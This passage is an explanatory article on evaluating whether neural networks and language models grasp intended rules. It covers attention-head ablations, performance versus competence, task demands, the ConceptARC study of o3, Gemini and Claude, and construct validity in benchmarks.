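In the random split, how a network was built predicted its rule better than its internals did. Looking inside helped when the test networks had settings absent from the predictor's training data. The same approach worked about as well on transformers trained to form questions, with a score of 0.76.

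### When removing the sign strengthens the rule

Li and colleagues disabled these heads by making their attention equal across all positions. They expected this to weaken the nesting rule, but the result depended on the type of head.

*Violation-detecting* heads always attend to the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Disabling attention in networks with these heads made the networks follow the nesting rule less often, as expected. *Sign-matching* heads attend to those positions only if the string also ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Disabling attention in networks with these heads made the networks follow the rule more often.

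Strings that separate the two rules always end with equal counts, so a sign-matching head attends to the positions that are in order, just as it would on a properly nested string. This may be why it pushes the network towards "true". The researchers suggest that these heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they work on ordinary strings and malfunction on the new ones. Either way, a head can be a good sign that a network has learned the nesting rule without helping the network apply it.

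The reversal appeared when the team sorted heads by their behaviour on the separating strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on ordinary strings, as they did for their predictions, disabling either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. About a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings behaved differently on the separating strings. In the question-formation networks, disabling the telltale heads made almost no difference.

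Disabling attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on the strings that distinguish the rules. Testing only ordinary strings would have made attention seem to matter little.

### How far this works on large models

Researchers can sometimes prove which rule a very small network follows, as Lan and colleagues did for a network that counts a's and b's. For large models, even the weaker methods are mostly untested.

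The full inductive bias probe needs about 100 fine-tuned copies of a model. Vafa and colleagues couldn't do that with proprietary models, so they ran a small substitute test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and a number for ten of them, and asked for the other numbers. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were the sizes of the gravitational force. Most of the predictions were poor. This shows that the models didn't recognise gravity unprompted, though they may still have known Newton's law. All three models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

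The continuation test is easier to apply because it needs only a model's answers. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models clues about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency in judging which further clues were possible.

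Looking inside a commercial model is harder than looking inside the networks Li and colleagues studied. They could train hundreds of networks and knew both candidate rules in advance, so they knew what to look for. With a commercial model, there is usually one network and no list of rules. Li and colleagues also expect any single attention head to matter less as models grow. But they cite a 2025 study of language models by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which internal features that affect a model's answers predicted its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features that don't.

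## What passing or failing a test shows about competence

Outsiders can rarely retrain a leading language model a hundred times or search it for a particular attention head, so they have to judge it by its answers. Cognitive scientists call those answers a system's *performance* and distinguish it from *competence*, the knowledge or ability the testers want to measure. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" probably knows the past tense of "swim" and just made a slip, but one who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

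If competence means having the intended rule, a test result can come about in four ways:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Has the rule | A pupil who can add gets the sums right | A baby who expects unsupported objects to fall still drops its toys |
| Lacks the rule | Hans taps out the sum when the questioner knows the answer | Nim, a chimpanzee, never masters the grammar of sign language |

The baby and the chimpanzee are examples from Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Babies let go of toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, the babies stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air, as if surprised. Researchers removed a similar obstacle for Nim, the chimpanzee, by teaching him signs, because a chimpanzee's throat may be unable to produce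 English. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn it.

The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on two probabilities:

odds of having the rule after a pass = odds before × P(pass | has the rule) / P(pass | lacks it)

In the leap-year example, systems with either rule always pass the ordinary held-out test, so the likelihood ratio for a pass, P(pass | has the rule) / P(pass | lacks the rule), is 1. A targeted probe raises this ratio because a system without the rule is unlikely to pass it. For a failure, the ratio is P(fail | has the rule) / P(fail | lacks the rule). A failure is weak evidence that a system lacks the rule if systems that have it often fail too.

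### Demands that have nothing to do with the ability

Firestone argues that people comparing humans and machines often overlook this second problem. One image-recognition network confidently labelled a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", although the pattern looks meaningless to people. The network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and none of them meant "looks a bit like a crossword but isn't one", so its answer may not show that networks see very differently from us. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of such labels, the participants picked the network's label more often than chance.

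Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of such obstacles, which psychologists call *task demands*. One of their tests uses pairs like "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". A tester can ask the model to reply 1 or 2 to show which sentence is more grammatical, but then the model must understand the question and match its preference to a number. The tester can also skip the question and check which sentence the model gives the higher probability.

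Across 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, comparing probabilities generally gave higher accuracy than asking the models outright. When asked, models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, scored little better than guessing, so a tester who used only that method would have concluded that they couldn't tell the sentences apart.

The gap between the methods also tended to be smaller for larger models, so a demanding test can exaggerate how much more competent a large model is than a small one. The evidence for this trend was strong for predicting the last word of a passage, borderline for grammar (p = 0.046), and not significant in one of the four tasks.

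McCoy and colleagues similarly reduced the demands of question formation by scoring only the first word. Whether a demand is extra depends on what the tester wants to measure. Large numbers are a fair way to make an arithmetic test harder, but they are an extra demand in altered school problems meant to test reasoning.

Reducing a test's demands can also make it easier to pass without the rule. A model could prefer the correct sentence only because "that chairs" is a rare pair of words, without having learned the difference between singular and plural.

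Not every failure can be attributed to the test. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine convolutional networks judged whether two simple shapes were the same. All of them performed at about chance. There were only two possible answers, the images were plain, and the experimenters had ruled out blurred vision as the reason people did better. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Firestone concludes that this was a real difference in ability, though a more accommodating test could still change that conclusion.

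### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models for the rule behind each answer and judged the rule and the answer separately. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles based on François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair showing the other after some change. The solver works out the change and applies it to a new grid.

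Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) built the ConceptARC benchmark, a set of 480 puzzles, to test whether systems that solve such puzzles have grasped the concepts behind them. The set has 30 puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside".

Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. Each model had to return a grid and a rule in words. The team classified the rules as intended, unintended (fits every demonstration but misses the concept) or incorrect (fails on a demonstration).

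In one puzzle, the intended change is to remove the top and bottom objects. These are some of the rules that people and models gave:

| Solver | Stated rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Intended |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
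| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule depends on the order of the digits, which are an arbitrary code for the colours. It fits the demonstrations by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often and return the one with the second-lowest number. On a row coloured 2, 5, 7, for example, both rules give 5. On a row coloured 5, 2, 7, the right answer is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. The two rules agreed on the actual test grid, so Claude got the puzzle right.

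### What the grids and the rules showed

With text input and no code, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% right on their first attempt. On accuracy alone, o3 looks at least as good as people at this kind of reasoning.

The table shows what happened when o3 could run code. The numbers of puzzles follow from the published percentages.

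| o3's stated rule | Text, grid right | Text, grid wrong | Images, grid right | Images, grid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 | 98 | 94 |
| Unintended | 76 | 61 | 27 | 62 |
| Incorrect | 23 | 42 | 15 | 156 |
| Unclear or missing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 28 |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 99 of its 363 correct grids (27%). The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. o3 gave an unintended rule for 137 puzzles but got the grid wrong on only 61 of them, so a single test grid revealed the unintended rule less than half the time.

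When the puzzles were shown as images, accuracy understated how often o3 had worked out the intended rule. It stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. About half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's had visual errors of this kind.

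If we take the stated rules at face value, o3 got the grid right with text 96% of the time when it had the intended rule and 48% of the time when it didn't. A right answer therefore only doubled the odds that it had the rule, while a wrong answer divided them by about 13. With images, o3 got the grid right 51% of the time when it had the rule and 15% of the time when it didn't. A right answer then raised the odds 3.5-fold, but a wrong answer cut them by less than half, so it was much weaker evidence of a missing rule than a wrong answer with text.

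The required answer format also added to the task's demands. Claude's accuracy on text puzzles without code rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the team accepted correct grids despite stray brackets, commas or similar formatting errors.

The size of the answer may also have affected accuracy. On puzzles about counting, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. On puzzles about cleaning up a pattern, where the solver must copy out most of the grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. But the models also produced an unusually high share of unintended rules on the clean-up puzzles, so copying errors can't fully explain the gap.

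### How far to trust the stated rules

The figure for people is the least certain. The original experimenters collected rules only for correct grids, and the team couldn't classify 19% of those. Excluding the unclassified cases raises the share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If all of the unclassified cases were faulty, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That's very unlikely, but the true gap could be a good deal smaller than 20 percentage points.

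The 73% may also understate what people can do. IndiaAI's *Humans outperform AI in a reasoning test* reports that average human accuracy in the original study was above 80% for every concept and above 90% for 11 of the 16.

People might also have used number-based shortcuts if they had received digits instead of colours, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning the claim that high ARC scores show humanlike abstraction, and those scores come from models that receive digits.

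Classifying a rule takes judgement. Four members of the team independently classified 192 rules, and each pair agreed on about 85% of them on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70. The models' rules varied from run to run. When the team ran 48 text puzzles three times without code, the overall percentages hardly changed, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles. The results therefore describe overall tendencies rather than a fixed rule that a model applies to a particular puzzle. Newer models may give different results.

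A model's stated rule may not describe what it actually did. The team checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, and for o3's text answers it did in 98.1% of cases. But this check can't show which rule the model used in the cases that matter most, where an unintended rule and the intended rule both give the right grid.

The 61 wrong grids with unintended rules are better evidence that o3 was using those rules. So few of o3's grids failed to match the rules it stated that most of the 61 must be what the unintended rules produce. That would be hard to explain if o3 had been using the intended rules and just describing them badly.

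### Whether several tests measure the same ability

Most benchmarks collect only scores, not the rules behind them. Psychologists face a similar problem with traits such as openness to experience, which they can't measure directly. They call such a trait a *construct*, and a test has *construct validity* if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. In an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applies psychologists' methods to language models.

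Two of the requirements concern how scores on different tests correlate. *Convergent validity* means that scores on tests of the same ability correlate, so a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should tend to do well on another. *Discriminant validity* means that these scores correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. If mathematics scores correlate just as strongly with history scores, they may reflect general skill at benchmarks.

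The simplest way to estimate both is a factor model,

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of a model's test scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, and e is the error peculiar to each test. The table L records how strongly each test depends on each ability. If two tests measure ability c, their entries for c should both be clearly above zero (convergent validity). A test of something else should have a lower entry for c than either of them (discriminant validity).

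Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Scores on nearly all the tasks were positively correlated, with an average of 0.64, partly because larger models do better on most tasks. After Kearns allowed for model size, the average correlation was still 0.48.

In an ordinary factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns's version lets abilities depend on the tested model's size, and has scores rise from the guessing level along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In that version, three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single large factor was mostly a stand-in for size. But a version that kept the curve and left out size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems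 to account for most of the difference.

A useful estimate of ability should also predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. Kearns's estimates had a lower average error than the leading alternative, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

These methods can't rule out a shortcut that works on every test. If several horses like Hans differed in how well they read a questioner's head movements, their scores on two arithmetic tests would agree closely, so the tests would have convergent validity. Discriminant validity would fail, because arithmetic scores would agree just as closely with spelling scores. That failure would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't reveal what the horses were doing. Pfungst found out what Hans was doing by changing what the horse could see.

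### Is an unintended rule a defect?

Beger and colleagues don't call unintended rules wrong, because these rules fit the demonstrations. But they argue that models need to grasp people's concepts to generalise and explain their reasoning in ways people can understand. They accept that unhumanlike reasoning is sometimes an advantage, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences.

Some researchers question using people as the standard. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, separate the question of how to compare models fairly with people from whether models should be humanlike at all. Kearns argues that researchers should look for a model's abilities in its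 scores instead of importing categories from human psychology.

People don't always find the intended rule either. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, searched for short programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles, and found them for about half of those answers. The programs tended to be simpler than the intended rule, and many fitted only some of the demonstrations. Only 1.7% of the reproduced errors came from a rule that fitted every demonstration, which LeGris and colleagues call "arguably equally valid".

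By contrast, about half of o3's wrong text answers on ConceptARC came with an unintended rule that fitted every demonstration. The comparison is loose because the puzzles and methods differ, and the search covered only programs a few changes away from the intended one. Still, it suggests that people who get these puzzles wrong more often use a rule that doesn't fit all the demonstrations, while o3 more often finds an unintended rule that happens to fit them all.

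Whether that is a defect depends on where, if anywhere, the two rules disagree. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini decided whether a cell was outside a shape by checking for a path of empty cells to the edge of the grid. The team counted this as unintended because it substitutes connections between cells for the idea of containment. But having a path to the edge is close to what being outside a closed shape means, and a programmer might well define it that way, so it's hard to see what Gemini got wrong.

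In a puzzle with a stack of overlapping shapes, Claude's rule took the bottom shape to be the one that fills the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works on all the puzzle's test grids, but it would fail if a sparse shape lay on top of a solid one. Rules that use the order of the colour numbers are even more fragile, because renumbering the colours can break them without changing the picture.

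Beger and colleagues made a first attempt to measure how much models depend on the digits that stand for colours in ARC puzzles. They tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on the original puzzles. When they replaced each digit with a symbol such as & or @, accuracy fell from about 79% to 65%. GPT-5.2 may have been using the digits' numerical properties, or it may just have had less practice at reading grids of symbols. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help to distinguish these explanations, because the notation would stay familiar and only rules that depend on the numbers should work less well.
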